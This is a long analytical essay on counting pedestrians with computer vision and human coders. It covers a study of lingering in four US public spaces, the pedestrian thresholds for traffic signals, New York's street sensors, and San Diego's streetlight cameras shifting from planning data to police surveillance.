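In *Exploring the social life of urban spaces through AI* (2025), Salazar-Miranda, Fan and colleagues used software to do the coders' job. Their 2024 working paper, *Shifting Patterns of Social Interaction*, describes the method at length. They kept only stretches of film in which the camera was still and nothing blocked it, which left 638 minutes, a little over a quarter of what the coders had covered. A detector from the YOLO family marked the pedestrians, a tracker linked the detections, and fixed rules handled the remaining coding.

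- **Lingering:** a person moves at less than 0.5 metres per second for more than 5 seconds.
- **Group:** two people stay within 1.9 metres of each other for more than 2 seconds, and either they move in similar directions or both are slower than 0.5 metres per second.
- **Encounter:** a person joins a group after entering the scene alone at least 5 seconds earlier.

The data support the speed limit, since speeds in the films formed two clusters, one of them below 0.5 metres per second. Comfortable walking speeds average between 1.2 and 1.47 metres per second. The distance is based on the anthropologist Edward T. Hall's 1.2-metre limit for personal space, to which the team added 35 centimetres for each person's shoulders.

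By these rules, 43% of people were lingering in the older films and 26% in the newer ones. Average walking speed, excluding lingerers, rose from 1.25 to 1.41 metres per second. The share of people alone barely changed, from 67% to 68%. Encounters fell from 5.5% to 2% of people entering, with the steepest drop at Downtown Crossing, from 8% to 1%.

### One woman at a shop window

In a hypothetical film of Downtown Crossing, a woman walks into view, stops at a shop window after four seconds, looks at it for eight, and is out of view two seconds later. While she stands there, a stranger stops a metre and a half away for three seconds to look at the same window.

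The software records her as lingering because she stood still for more than five seconds. It puts her in a group with the stranger because both were slow and close together for more than two seconds. It also records an encounter if the stranger arrived at least five seconds after she did. She was in view for only 14 seconds, so the human coders would see her in one still at most and could not count her as lingering. If they played the film, they would see that she and the stranger neither spoke nor arrived together, and would mark her as alone.

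The software can also miss lingering that a coder would count. If a man paced up and down on the phone for ten minutes at 0.7 metres per second, the software would never count him as lingering, but a coder would from the second still image. Whyte had filmed similar behaviour, with two men wandering about as they talked. If mobile phones made pacing more common, the software's rule would miss some of the new lingering.

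Salazar-Miranda and colleagues attribute their higher share of lingerers to the coders' stricter definition. The percentages probably also differ because they count different things. The software's figure is the share of people lingering in an average frame, and people who stay appear in many more frames than people who pass through. If 95 people cross a square in ten seconds each and five stay for four minutes, only 5% of the visitors linger, but they make up 56% of the people in an average frame.

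### Opposite trends

Different definitions of lingering can explain why one study reports 4% and the other 43%, but they don't so easily explain why lingering rose in one and fell in the other. Salazar-Miranda and colleagues still found a decline when they tried longer minimum times for lingering. In the coders' data, lingering time per 100 people rose at all four places, even at Downtown Crossing, where fewer people lingered but those who did stayed much longer.

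Downtown Crossing is also where the studies' results differ most on the share of people who were with others. The coders found that the share of people in groups rose from 31% to 47%, whereas the software measured a fall of ten percentage points in the share in pairs. At the Bryant Park corner, both methods showed more people together. The coders covered nearly four hours of film from each period at Downtown Crossing, while the software analysed 43 minutes from 1979 and 63 minutes from 2010, so the choice of film may explain part of the difference.

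The coders' results on groups are stronger evidence than the software's, because the coders had over three times as much film and could use touch and talk as clues. When a researcher checked the software's grouping of more than 3,000 pedestrians, its labels matched the researcher's in 88% of cases. But a program that labelled everyone "alone" would have matched in roughly 67%, because about two thirds of people were alone.

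### April and December

The working paper lists a single filming date for each place in each period. Bryant Park was filmed on 10 April 1980 and 5 December 2008, and the December cold may have made people hurry past. Whyte's correlation between sitters and sun had disappeared within weeks, with a smaller change in the weather than between those two dates.

The films also start at different times of day. The 1979 film of Chestnut Street starts at 10:30 in the morning and the 2010 film at 8:33, when more people are on their way to work. At Downtown Crossing, the older film starts at 9:50 and the newer one just before noon.

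Weather and rush hour are unlikely to explain everything, because walking speed rose by a similar amount at all four places and the season of filming did not shift in the same direction at each. A difference in equipment would affect all four. Whyte filmed from roofs and windows. Hampton's team could not get permission to use the same positions, so they put a camera on a 16-foot stand. From a lower camera, people block one another from view more often, and the tracker is more likely to lose them. A broken track looks like a person leaving, which would raise the share of people who seem to leave within 20 seconds, and that share rose from 80% to 92%. Broken tracks can also hide lingering, although they sometimes create false encounters.

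The team also used a different version of the detector for each period. The standard version did poorly on the grainy old film, so they retrained it on 260 labelled images from 1980, which raised its precision from 67% to 90% and its recall from 84% to 93%. On an overall accuracy score from 0 to 1, the retrained version reached 0.78 on the old film, compared with 0.68 for the standard version on the new film. Errors that differ between the two periods do not cancel out when the periods are compared.

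A 1977 travel survey provides an independent check on the software's speed measurements. The median speed of 80 walking trips in the three cities was 1.24 metres per second, close to the software's 1.22 for the old films. The survey's mean was higher, at 1.34, and the walkers of 2010 were only about 5% faster than that.

Faster walking would itself reduce encounters, because people spend less time in view. On a 20-metre stretch, the rise in speed shortens a crossing from 16 seconds to about 14. After the five-second wait that the rule requires, the time left for an encounter falls by about a sixth. That would lower 5.5% to 4.6%, still well above 2%.

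### Fourteen per cent, two fifths or half

Accounts of the study differ on how much lingering fell. MIT News' *Pedestrians now walk faster and linger less, researchers find* and the working paper's introduction both give 14%. The abstracts of the working paper and the published article report that time spent lingering halved in all four places. The working paper's results section gives a fall from 43% to 26%.

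That last pair of figures is the one to use, and it shows a drop of 17 percentage points, or about 40% of the original share. "Halved" is either a generous rounding of 40% or a reference to lingering time, for which the main text gives no separate figures. The 14% matches neither the percentage-point drop nor the relative drop. It equals the share of people lingering at Downtown Crossing in 2010, which may be a coincidence.

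The 15% rise in speed is also approximate. The rounded figures in the working paper give a rise of about 13% in the mean and about 16% in the median. The human study's figure of a 329% decline in pairs of women at Downtown Crossing must be an error, because a decline cannot exceed 100%.

### What the software adds, and what to build

The strongest argument for automation is that it saves labour. The coders needed 2,000 hours, while the trained software took minutes, according to the essay in Vital City. The software also applies one rule to every frame, and researchers can change a threshold and rerun the whole analysis, as Salazar-Miranda and colleagues did. Members of the team have since begun collecting film of 40 European squares, which would be very slow to analyse by hand.

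The software worked faster than human coders but captured less detail. It did not record gender, so it could not have detected what Hampton and colleagues considered the main change of the period. Salazar-Miranda and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of encounters can't distinguish friends from strangers, planned meetings from chance ones, or a friendly chat from a confrontation. They also caution that four places are a small sample and that changes in behaviour, land use or the places themselves could all have contributed to their results.

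Their explanations are therefore guesses. One is that higher wages made time more valuable, but the fastest walkers in both periods were on Chestnut Street, where earnings were lower than around Bryant Park or Downtown Crossing. Another is that people now meet in coffee shops. Salazar-Miranda told Newsweek that one interpretation is that public social life has weakened. The newest film dates from 2010, so it is weak evidence of how people walk in 2026.

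The researchers suggest that designers use such data to decide where to put benches and to find blocked sightlines that lead to collisions. They also cite the museum steps, where people still linger in an expensive district, as a sign that an attractive place can slow people down. These ideas are sensible, but the study did not test them because it compared two periods rather than two designs.

The best clue about design comes from the human coders. Hampton and colleagues suspect that fewer people lingered at Downtown Crossing because someone had removed a row of benches. A city could test this by putting some benches back and counting again soon afterwards, since Whyte found that people settled into a pattern of using new seats by the second day.

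## When a pedestrian count decides whether a crossing gets a signal

Whyte's counts helped New York write one rule for all its new plazas, but American traffic engineers use counts to make decisions about individual crossings. When residents ask for a traffic light, an engineer counts the people who cross there and compares the total with a threshold in the *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices* (MUTCD), the national standard for road signs, signals and markings. If the total is too low, the request often fails. But the total may be low because people avoid the crossing, or because the count missed some of those who used it.

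### How the test works

The current manual is the 11th edition, published in December 2023. *National Standards for Traffic Control Devices* (Federal Highway Administration, 2026) describes the manual's revisions, which took effect on 5 March 2026, as minor technical corrections.

A city must carry out an engineering study before it installs a permanent signal. The manual's chapter *Traffic Control Signal Needs Studies* sets out nine tests, or "warrants", for the engineer to consider. The fourth, Pedestrian Volume, applies where traffic on a major street is so heavy that pedestrians wait too long to cross.

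The engineer needs the number of vehicles on the major street, in both directions, and the number of pedestrians who cross it during the same hour of an average day. If these two counts give a point above the curve on a chart, the city should consider a signal. The hour can be any four consecutive quarter-hours. A street can also qualify based on four separate hours, using a different curve.

The table gives approximate values for the one-hour curve in the Federal Highway Administration's *Figure 4C-7. Warrant 4, Pedestrian Peak Hour* (2009), which comes from the previous edition of the manual. *National Standards for Traffic Control Devices* (2023), the agency's notice adopting the 11th edition, mentions research into new thresholds for this test but does not announce any.

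| Vehicles per hour | Pedestrians per hour on the curve |
| --- | --- |
| 400 | 650 |
| 700 | 420 |
| 1,000 | 280 |
| 1,200 | 200 |
| 1,400 | 150 |
| 1,500 or more | 133 |

The required number of pedestrians falls as traffic rises because the test is about delay. A road with 400 vehicles an hour has plenty of gaps, so stopping the cars is justified only when many people are crossing. The test accounts for danger only by applying a lower curve where the speed limit, or the speed that 85% of drivers keep within, is above 35 miles per hour. Isolated communities of under 10,000 people can also use this curve. Its minimum is 93 pedestrians an hour, according to a companion chart, *Figure 4C-8. Warrant 4, Pedestrian Peak Hour (70% Factor)* (2009).

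Suppose a street has a 30 mph limit that drivers mostly obey. In its busiest hour, it carries 1,400 vehicles and a camera counts 141 people crossing. The street needs more than 150 people crossing to qualify for a signal, so it falls ten short. If drivers went 36 mph, the threshold would drop to 93 and the street would qualify.

Side-road traffic can also justify a signal. Where both roads have one lane each way, 75 vehicles an hour on the side road can be enough if the major road carries 750. At that level of traffic, the one-hour pedestrian test requires about 400 people. The two tests are not fully comparable, because the vehicle test covers eight hours, but an engineer who has both counts may still find it easier to justify a signal for a small number of cars than for a larger number of people on foot.

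### What happens when a street fails

A city does not have to install a signal at a crossing that passes the test, and *Traffic Control Signal Needs Studies* allows one where no warrant is met, provided that an engineering study explains why a signal is the best solution. In practice, the numbers have often been decisive. In comments to the Federal Highway Administration, supporters of more flexibility complained that when volumes fall short, many agencies refuse to consider a signal that might help.

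The agency responded in 2023 by changing the tests from a "Standard", which is mandatory, to "Guidance", which is a recommendation. Some commenters opposed the change because they expected pressure for expensive signals in unsuitable places. The agency partly shares this concern, since a signal in the wrong place can make a junction less safe for some users, but it adopted the change so that engineers would give other evidence more weight.

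The new status helps an engineer who wants to approve a signal, but one who would rather refuse can still cite the same curve. *Hit or Miss?*, published by Salud America!, a health programme in San Antonio, makes this complaint and gives a crossing in Boise, Idaho, as an example.

### The people who stay away

Many residents of one Boise neighbourhood cross a road mid-block to reach a market, because the round trip on foot via the signalised crosswalk takes 24 minutes. The city considered a pedestrian hybrid beacon, which stops traffic when someone wants to cross and lets drivers go once the person has cleared their side of the road. Hybrid beacons delay traffic less than full signals and have much lower thresholds for installation. The city counted 18 people an hour, below the minimum of 20 for this spot, and refused the beacon.

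Those 18 people had all been willing to cross without help. The count left out anyone who found the road too frightening and stayed at home, and anyone who drove to the market instead. Planners call these missing trips suppressed or latent demand. What appears to be a reader's comment on Seattle Bike Blog (2019) describes elderly churchgoers gathering into a group before crossing a road, for "safety in numbers". People who feel unsafe at a crossing probably use it less than they would like.

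Estimating how many people stay away is much harder, because nobody can count trips that didn't happen. But planners can easily calculate how many would change the result. In Boise, if one in ten of the people who wanted to cross stayed away, the true demand was 20, enough for the beacon. On the street with 141 pedestrians, one in fifteen staying away would be enough to change the result.

There is little direct evidence on whether the real share is that large. Day, Premachandra and Bullock found that pedestrians' requests to cross at a signalised junction rose by 9% when engineers gave them a phase to themselves, with all the cars stopped. An increase of that size would raise a count of 141 people to 154, which would meet the threshold for a signal.

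The comparison is loose, though, because this junction already had a signal. The researchers measured the share of signal cycles in which someone called for a crossing, and one call may represent one person or ten. They also link the rise to people who had been crossing elsewhere on the block, and found that activity at the junction rose in snow, when crossing mid-block is harder. So the 9% probably includes many people who only changed where they crossed. It shows that design affects where people turn up, but it doesn't measure how many trips people forgo because of a bad crossing.

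A better study would count people before and after a crossing gets a signal, both there and at neighbouring crossings, and at similar crossings that don't get one. Counts at the neighbouring crossings would show how many people had only switched crossings, and counts at the similar ones would show how the numbers would have changed without a signal. In 2023, the Federal Highway Administration reported that a national research project was examining latent demand along with the volume thresholds, and said it would use the results to consider revising the thresholds.

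*Traffic Control Signal Needs Studies* explains that a count may not reflect young, elderly or disabled people "if the absence of a signal restrains their mobility". A study may therefore also list nearby places that serve these groups, and requests from disabled people for a better crossing. But collecting this information is optional, and the manual gives no method for converting a request into a number on the chart.

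### Other grounds for a signal

A street that fails on pedestrian volume could still qualify for a signal under some of the other warrants. The school warrant requires only 20 children in the busiest hour at an established school crossing, and fewer safe gaps in traffic than there are minutes in the period when the children cross.

At a typical four-way junction, the crash test requires five crashes in a year that involve a pedestrian or vehicles colliding at an angle, or three if each caused death or injury. The city must also have tried other remedies without success, and the street must have either enough vehicles or at least 80% of the pedestrians that the volume test requires. For the street with 1,400 vehicles, 80% is 120 people, so its 141 pedestrians would be enough. If other remedies had failed, the street would still need the required number of crashes to pass.

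The National Association of City Transportation Officials (NACTO) complained that the Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices (MUTCD) still encourages engineers to wait until several people have been hurt or killed before adding a signal, Salud America! reports. In *Thousand-page document governing nearly every street in the U.S. gets a refresh*, NACTO also blames the manual for much of the unsafe design of American streets. Smart Growth America, a planning organisation, welcomed the added flexibility in a statement by Cova (2023), *Newly updated MUTCD doesn't go far enough to protect pedestrians*, but called incremental improvements a "lackluster" response to historic numbers of pedestrian deaths.

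The Federal Highway Administration answers that nothing in the manual prevents a city from designing walkable streets. That is true of road width and corner shape, but it doesn't help a pedestrian who needs traffic to stop in order to cross.

Engineers can also use a forecast. The manual advises them to estimate hourly volumes if a location is under development or if a present count can't represent future traffic. The guide *Signals and Signs* gives the example of a new park, where a city could install a signal based on the crossings it expects. In most cases, the manual also recommends that the city check within a year of switching the signal on whether real traffic justifies it, and take it out of normal operation if not. Forecasting is the manual's closest provision for people who don't yet cross at a location. Using it for an old road that people avoid would be harder to justify, because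 nothing is under construction there and an engineer can easily get a count.

Utah has gone further for marked crosswalks, which may or may not have a signal. Its engineers used to struggle to justify new crosswalks because they lacked tools that considered latent demand, according to *Latent Pedestrian Demand Now Considered in Crosswalk Guidelines & Tools*. The state's guidelines now combine pedestrian counts with nearby land use, bus and rail stops, the distance to the next crossing, crash history and other factors. A school or bus stop across a road is evidence that people want to cross there, even if nobody crosses on a given day.

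### The people the camera misses

Suppressed demand would distort even a perfect count. Counting by camera adds another shortfall, because detectors miss some of the people who do cross.

Poor light is one cause of undercounting. Dobler, Vani and Dam trained their detector for New York's traffic cameras on 3,918 images, all taken in daylight. When they ran it in the summer of 2017, they found that it missed more people around sunset. This did not affect their evening rush-hour counts, because the sun never set before about seven o'clock. In December, the sun sets in New York at about half past four, so the same detector would have to count people going home from work in the dark. An engineer who used it in winter could undercount pedestrians in the hour when the street might have enough of them to qualify for a signal.

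Height probably matters too. The Axis manual specifies that a person should fill at least 4% of the image's height. A child two thirds as tall as an adult falls below that limit at about two thirds of the distance at which the adult does, and so does a wheelchair user whose head is at the child's height. Parked cars and taller companions also hide short people more easily. This reasoning is based only on geometry, and a detector trained on enough pictures of children and wheelchair users might do much better than the geometry suggests.

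Researchers can't tell from geometry whether a detector also misses people with darker skin more often. To find out, they have to calculate recall separately for each group, which requires test images in which people have labelled the group's members. Dobler and colleagues had every pedestrian labelled in 286 daytime and night-time test images, but they report a single recall figure for everyone. Overall recall can be high even when a detector misses many people in a small group. A detector that finds 95% of the able-bodied adults who make up nine tenths of a crowd, but only half of everyone else, still has an overall recall above 90%.

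Testing accuracy for small groups also takes a lot of footage. If the true recall for wheelchair users is about 70%, a city needs roughly 330 labelled wheelchair users to estimate it to within five percentage points. At most crossings that would take weeks of recording, so an afternoon's comparison with a human counter isn't enough.

Suppose that 157 people crossed the street but the camera counted only 141. Of those who crossed, 131 walked at an ordinary pace and 26 walked slowly, many with a walking stick or frame. These figures are invented to show the arithmetic.

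| | Crossed | Detected | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary pace | 131 | 123 | 94% |
| Slow | 26 | 18 | 69% |
| Total | 157 | 141 | 90% |

An observer who saw everyone would count 157 pedestrians, enough for the street to meet the threshold for a signal. The camera counts 141, which is too few, although 90% is a respectable recall.

Missing eight slow walkers lowers the camera's count, but it could have a larger effect on the threshold. The manual allows the city to cut the pedestrian requirement by up to half if the 15th-percentile crossing speed is below 3.5 feet (1.07 metres) per second, meaning that more than 15% of people cross more slowly than that. On this street 17% do, so the threshold could fall from 150 to as low as 75. But only 13% of the people the camera detected were slow, so an engineer who took speeds from the same camera would conclude that the street did not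 qualify for the cut and leave the threshold at 150.

If the detector had found slow walkers as reliably as everyone else, the total would have been about 148, still short of 150. But the street would have qualified for the lower threshold and easily met it. Suppressed demand can cause the same problem even without a camera, because people who need a long time to cross have the most reason to stay away.

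The two shortfalls multiply. Extending the earlier formula for a camera's total gives

reported total = people who want to cross × (1 − share who stay away) × recall ÷ precision

If 174 people want to cross and a tenth of them stay away, 157 cross. A camera with recall of 0.9 and no false detections counts 141 of them. A better detector can raise the count to 157, but no detector can count the 17 people who stay away.

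### New York's street sensors

New York's transport department is expanding its sensors from 20 locations to about 100 because older counting methods are either expensive or limited to a single day, and often both. According to the City of New York, permanent automatic counters for pedestrians and cyclists were usually on particular facilities such as off-street paths. Cameras in traffic control centres mostly monitored vehicles. The city's report *How NYC Moves* (2024) also recommends using computer vision to gather transport data.

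The signal test shows why longer counts would help. If an average of 150 people cross a street in its busiest hour, each arriving independently, chance alone would bring the total down to 141 or fewer on about one day in four. A city that counts for one day could easily refuse a signal because it happened to count on a quiet day. Averaging over 25 weekdays cuts the typical error from about 12 people to between two and three. Weather and school holidays make real counts vary more than this, which strengthens the case for counting longer.

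A continuous count can also capture a busy period in mid-afternoon, when schools close, that an engineer may miss by counting only during the morning and evening rush. Sensors that record paths can show people crossing in the middle of a block, which NYC DOT gives as an example of how the data could help it find places for new crosswalks. These sensors would record people like those 18 in Boise without anyone having to send an observer.

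Counting for more days makes the average more precise, but it doesn't correct the error from a detector that misses a tenth of the people, or the same group, every day. Accuracy checks therefore matter, and New York has published few details of them. According to the department's 2023 slides, it was assessing how well the sensors detected and classified people, and which conditions made them perform worse. The slides also mention comparing the sensors with 12-hour manual counts. The City of New York later reported that the department was satisfied with the counts, but it gives no separate results for children, wheelchair users or people with different skin tones.

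The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Leveraging Existing Infrastructure and Computer Vision for Pedestrian Detection* (2022) describes a university system that used New York's ordinary traffic cameras and achieved "high detection accuracy" of 86% to 96%. That range covers several tasks, including finding double-parked cars and monitoring bus lanes, and the case study doesn't define accuracy, so it can't be compared with the 43% recall that Dobler and his co-authors measured on the same camera network. The case study's cost estimate of $500 to $1,700 a year for a system of 68 cameras, excluding the cameras themselves, is more useful. At that price, a city could afford to count people at many more crossings than it could staff with human counters.

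The department has shown that the sensors can record street use in detail. Its 2023 slides compare mopeds in the bike lane with mopeds among the cars on Sixth Avenue, and chart cyclists' speeds on Central Park Drive. But the June 2026 announcement describes redesign as a future use and names no street changed because of the data. The only decision that the project page records from the pilot is to keep the sensors running. That is a small result for three years of data, although street projects are slow and the first sensors were installed to test the technology.

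The slides also describe a plan to use the sensor data to train models that estimate how many people use streets across the city. Such models could estimate pedestrian numbers in places where no one has ever counted them. But because few people walk along hostile roads, the models would predict low numbers for other hostile roads. A planner who read those predictions as a measure of need would repeat Boise's mistake across a whole city.

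The same network could help measure suppressed demand. If the city adds a signal or a crosswalk near one of its 100 sites, it will have counts from before and after the change, and other sites to compare them with. In 2023 NYC DOT promised to publish the pilot's data but, according to the slides, only if the department was comfortable with their accuracy. If the counts were published with the dates of street changes, outside researchers could do a before-and-after study, which the debate over thresholds has lacked.

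### Body language in Las Vegas

Las Vegas has installed crosswalk software from Intelligent Security Systems that goes beyond counting pedestrians. It detects their body language and eye contact, according to *New AI That Detects Body Language And Eye Contact* (Chemello, 2026), an article on the car website Jalopnik. Chemello thinks the software probably won't prevent deaths and objects that the taxpayers who live with it never voted for it or agreed to it.

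A system like this could be useful at a crossing that few people use, since one person about to step into the road is reason enough to act. But posture and gaze vary between people and are harder to interpret than presence. A blind pedestrian may make no eye contact, and someone with a walking frame may look hesitant while intending to cross. If the software misreads them, it will fail people who are also easy to miss in a count. Judging body language also requires observing each person more closely than counting does, which makes the objection about consent more serious.

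Deaths at any one crosswalk are rare, so it will take a long time to establish whether a new signal saves lives. For a new device meant to make drivers yield, the Federal Highway Administration suggests that a trained observer could get a quicker measure by counting how many drivers yield before and after installation.

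## San Diego's streetlights, from pedestrian counts to police evidence

New York has built its sensor network slowly, but San Diego started with thousands of sensors. In December 2016 its city council approved a plan to fit streetlights with camera sensors, mainly to save energy and collect data on traffic, parking and pedestrians. Planners got little from the counts, but detectives found the video very useful. The city shut the network down in 2020, approved a new one for the police in 2023, and voted in November 2026 to get rid of that one too.

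Function creep occurs when a system approved for one purpose comes to be used for others. San Diego's streetlights seem to be a clear example, although people disagree about how much the original approval allowed.

### An energy project with cameras

The council voted unanimously for a contract with GE Current, a lighting company then owned by General Electric. The San Diego City Attorney's *Report on Intelligent Cities Street Lights* (2020) describes a plan for about 8,600 LED lights, with sensor units on about 4,200 of them. The city ended up with roughly 3,200 sensor units. The project cost about $30 million. GE lent the money, and the city expected to repay it from lower electricity bills.

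*San Diego's SMART City Program*, a 2018 city fact sheet, listed uses such as pedestrian safety, directing drivers to free parking spaces and planning. It also promised residents, "No personally identifiable information will be collected by the new streetlight systems." The city's 2019 fact sheet, *Smart Streetlights Project Overview*, again described the data as "anonymous metadata", but added that each unit stored video, which police could request when investigating serious crimes. The City Attorney later acknowledged that the video might identify people, so the 2018 promise was wrong about the video.

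The council's own papers were vaguer, listing "public safety" as a use of the poles alongside traffic control and parking. The contract's price list also included a software service that gave access to photos and video. City Attorney Mara Elliott cited both in 2020 when asked what the council had known. But the local news site Voice of San Diego reported that nobody discussed police access during the approval. Two councilmen who had voted for the lights, Scott Sherman and Chris Cate, did not learn that police were using the cameras until Voice of San Diego contacted them in 2019. The police themselves took well over a year to realise that the streetlights had cameras, according to the San Diego Union-Tribune's *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026).

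Tech Policy Press' *San Diego street smarts and surveillance* takes the middle position that the city's slides showed the potential for surveillance, but officials emphasised open data instead. That seems right, since "public safety" can mean a better crosswalk or a murder investigation, and the council approved the phrase without deciding which it meant.

### Two streams from one camera

Each unit had a camera, a microphone and sensors for temperature and pressure. A computer inside the unit analysed the video (edge processing) and every five minutes sent a coded record of what had gone past. If a red Subaru drove by, the record gave only the vehicle's size, direction and speed and the time it passed, not its colour or make. The video stayed on the unit until new video overwrote it.

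| | Coded records | Video |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where the city kept it | In the cloud | On the streetlight |
| For how long | Seven years, or indefinitely (city documents differ) | Five days, unless police copied it |
| Who could use it | Anyone | Authorised police staff |
| Could it show who someone was? | Not directly | Yes |

The San Diego Reader reported that a city data policy signed in February 2019 gave the police exclusive control of the video. Planners could not watch it, even to see why a count looked odd.

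The counts did not depend on storing video. Portland, Oregon, used the same GE hardware and software only for planning and kept no footage. In November 2019, before the public row reached its height, a deputy city attorney told San Diego's council that the city could do the same by setting the storage time to zero. It could also stop paying Genetec, the company whose service pulled video off the units for the police.

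### What became of the counts

Voice of San Diego found that by May 2020, only about a dozen of the more than 3,000 sensors were producing data on pedestrians. Most of the others recorded vehicles, but developers could not use that data to build parking apps because it showed how many cars entered and left an area, not which spaces were empty. "The parking data is just wrong," said Eric Busboom, director of the San Diego Regional Data Library. In principle, arrivals minus departures gives the number of parked cars, but each car the sensor misses makes the total wrong until somebody corrects it.

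The delay had ordinary causes. Staff first had to check that each sensor worked and covered the right piece of street, which took until October 2019. Each unit could also process only so much at once, so the city had to choose what to detect. Officials hoped to add five to ten pedestrian and cycle sensors a week. Even at ten a week, covering half the network would have taken almost three years.

The Sustainability Department used the data to study how stay-at-home orders were changing the number of people on foot, though a dozen sites are too few to show much about a whole city. Busboom used it to map where San Diegans go to party. Programmers at hackathons came up with an app for finding the quietest walking route and a "digital cane" to help visually impaired people cross the street, according to IEEE Spectrum's *San Diego Installs Smart Streetlights to Monitor the Metropolis*. In 2020,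 however, city officials knew of no app that the public could use.

Publishing better counts would have carried its own risk. Cedric Whitney, a visiting scholar at the University of California San Diego, worked with doctoral students to examine whether pedestrian flows could reveal the location of a homeless encampment. Such data can affect the people there without identifying anyone, because someone who knows the location can go and move them on.

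The Port of San Diego, a smaller agency, gave the counting function a fairer trial. It installed 23 of the same kind of sensor along Harbor Drive and spent about $109,000 on equipment and data. According to Voice of San Diego, staff concluded after a year and a half that they could get equal or better information from human observers or from sensors already in the road. The harbour police were interested in the devices, but the port kept the trial to traffic, never turned on the gunshot detection and took the sensors down at the end of 2019. The trial shows that an agency can stop this technology from drifting into policing, but also why the drift was tempting, since counting alone did not justify the expense.

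### What became of the video

San Diego's police first requested streetlight footage in August 2018, after a killing downtown. They wrote their own rules for using it, which took effect in March 2019. Under these rules, officers requested recordings after a crime, and the City Attorney maintained that they did not watch live video. By the time of the shutdown, detectives had obtained footage 322 times and considered it critical or helpful 185 times (57%), according to the San Diego Police Department's *Cases Using Streetlight Footage* (2023).

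In October 2018, two robbers in Halloween-style masks killed Ghedeer "Tony" Radda at his flooring business downtown. The store's cameras filmed them, but the masks hid their faces. A streetlight camera is useful in such a case because it covers the pavement outside, where people take less care to hide their faces. According to the City Attorney, the streetlight video showed one of the killers walking ten blocks before he took off his mask. Investigators identified the suspects within hours of receiving the video.

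The following month, two cars collided on Rancho Bernardo Road, killing a woman whose husband was driving her. The other driver blamed the husband, but the video cleared him by showing that the other driver had run a red light. Police say they could not have determined fault without the video, and it led to a manslaughter case.

According to the Union-Tribune, prosecutors also used the footage to help convict a sheriff's deputy. It showed him fatally shooting a fleeing man outside the jail.

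The total of 185 is harder to assess than these cases. Detectives themselves judged whether footage was "helpful", which could mean anything from identifying a killer to confirming what time somebody left a bar. The figure also doesn't show how many cases they would have solved without the footage. The city was also careless with its numbers. On 28 January 2020, the City Attorney's report credited the footage with helping to solve more than 100 crimes, while a leaflet the same office issued that day, *10 Things You Should Know About Smart Streetlights* (2020), claimed more than 200. The larger number resembles the report's figure for investigations in which police had merely requested footage.

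The report also breaks down the cases by type. The categories add up to 246, the number of cases in which police had sought video by then.

| Type of case | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Serious collisions, hit-and-runs and impaired driving | 82 |
| Homicide or attempted homicide | 44 |
| Robbery or burglary | 36 |
| Felony assault with a weapon | 33 |
| Sexual assault | 13 |
| Vandalism or illegal dumping | 12 |
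| Other | 26 |

Officials had promised that police would use the video only for serious crimes. Vandalism cases make up a small part of the list, though critics cited them as a sign that the limit was slipping. At least one was a felony, in which a man dumped concrete blocks by the parking garage of a federal building. In 2020, police used the network to investigate protesters at Black Lives Matter demonstrations, as the journalist Jesse Marx recounts in *How San Diego Built a Surveillance Apparatus Under the Guise of “Sustainability”*. This did more than any other use to turn people against the cameras. Even if officers were looking for individual offenders, the video showed everyone who had come to protest against the police.

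### A network without an off switch

Dozens of community groups had formed the TRUST SD Coalition to oppose the lights. In the summer of 2020 the council blocked further funding, and Mayor Kevin Faulconer told his staff to shut the network down, but they found they couldn't.

General Electric had sold the technology to Ubicquia, a Florida company. Ubicquia's chief executive, Ian Aaron, offered to keep the police connected for free even after the units stopped collecting environmental and traffic data. Mayor Faulconer accepted, so for a time the city was preparing to keep the sensors only for police use and drop the purpose it had bought them for. After more protests, Faulconer changed his mind and asked Aaron to end the whole operation. Aaron replied that his company could write code for an off switch, but that "the units were not designed for this originally." He later added that the city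 would have to pay for earlier work first.

The city eventually cut the cameras' internet connection. They kept recording because they shared the streetlights' power, and police and prosecutors with a warrant could download video by hand at the pole before the five days ran out. The network later stopped working because nobody maintained it.

### The surveillance ordinance

In August 2022 the council unanimously passed the Transparent and Responsible Use of Surveillance Technology (TRUST) Ordinance. Local surveillance ordinances of this kind set out what a city department must do before it uses a device, rather than banning particular devices. In San Diego, the department has to explain what the technology does, propose a written policy for its use, and consult residents. A privacy advisory board of volunteers, some with expertise in law, computing or civil rights, then reviews the proposal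 and makes a recommendation. The council decides, and it must vote again after each annual report. The rule aimed most directly at function creep requires a department to get the council's approval before connecting a device to another technology.

The police soon sought approval under the ordinance for 500 new streetlight cameras paired with automated licence plate readers. A plate reader photographs each passing vehicle and stores its plate number, the time and the place in a searchable database. It can also alert officers when a stolen or wanted car goes by. In June 2023 the board recommended rejecting the plan because police had given too little information about suppliers, software, security and possible alternatives. The council approved the cameras 7–2 and the plate readers 6–3 in August, according to Axios' *San Diego approves smart streetlight cameras*. The majority argued that the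 new process had worked as intended.

The final contract was a five-year deal with Ubicquia, and Atlanta-based Flock Safety supplied the plate readers. *Three years after deactivation, smart streetlights are back in San Diego* (Wray, 2023) put the initial cost at about $3.5 million and the running cost at $2 million a year. Four years before this purchase, the 2019 police rules had barred plate readers from the streetlights "to safeguard privacy".

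The counts disappeared, and only the poles remained from the original planning project. In the 2025 version of its *Surveillance Use Policy*, the San Diego Police Department promises that data such as bicycle counts, pedestrian counts and directions of travel "will not be collected". This makes more sense as a limit on purpose than as a privacy measure, because an hourly total is far less revealing than the video, which police could keep for 13 days. The cameras were to be used only for investigating crime and responding to emergencies.

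### Renewed in 2025, removed in 2026

The yearly review in December 2025 followed a serious lapse. Tihut Tamrat reported in the newspaper Voice & Viewpoint that outside agencies had searched San Diego's licence plate data nearly 13,000 times without authorisation between 29 December 2023 and 17 January 2024. Mayor Todd Gloria blamed a configuration error that had opened the database to other police forces in California, and police chief Scott Wahl called it "an honest miss". Yet the department had stated in its annual report for 2024 that no unauthorised access had occurred.

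The privacy board asked the council to suspend the plate readers until police corrected the report. The board's *PAB Review and Recommendation* (2025) concluded that neither the police nor Flock was complying with the ordinance. A council committee unanimously declined to follow this advice, and on 9 December the full council voted 6–2 to keep using the streetlight cameras and 5–3 to keep using the plate readers.

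ABC 10News' *SD City Council says SDPD can keep using controversial surveillance technologies* reported that police credited the plate readers with assisting more than 600 investigations and over 420 arrests, and with the recovery of 440 stolen vehicles. Even Sean Elo-Rivera, a councilmember who voted against the plate readers, did not deny that they worked. Police also noted that vehicle theft fell by 20% between 2023 and 2024. That is weaker evidence, because separating the plate readers' effect from other causes would require a comparison with cities that don't have them.

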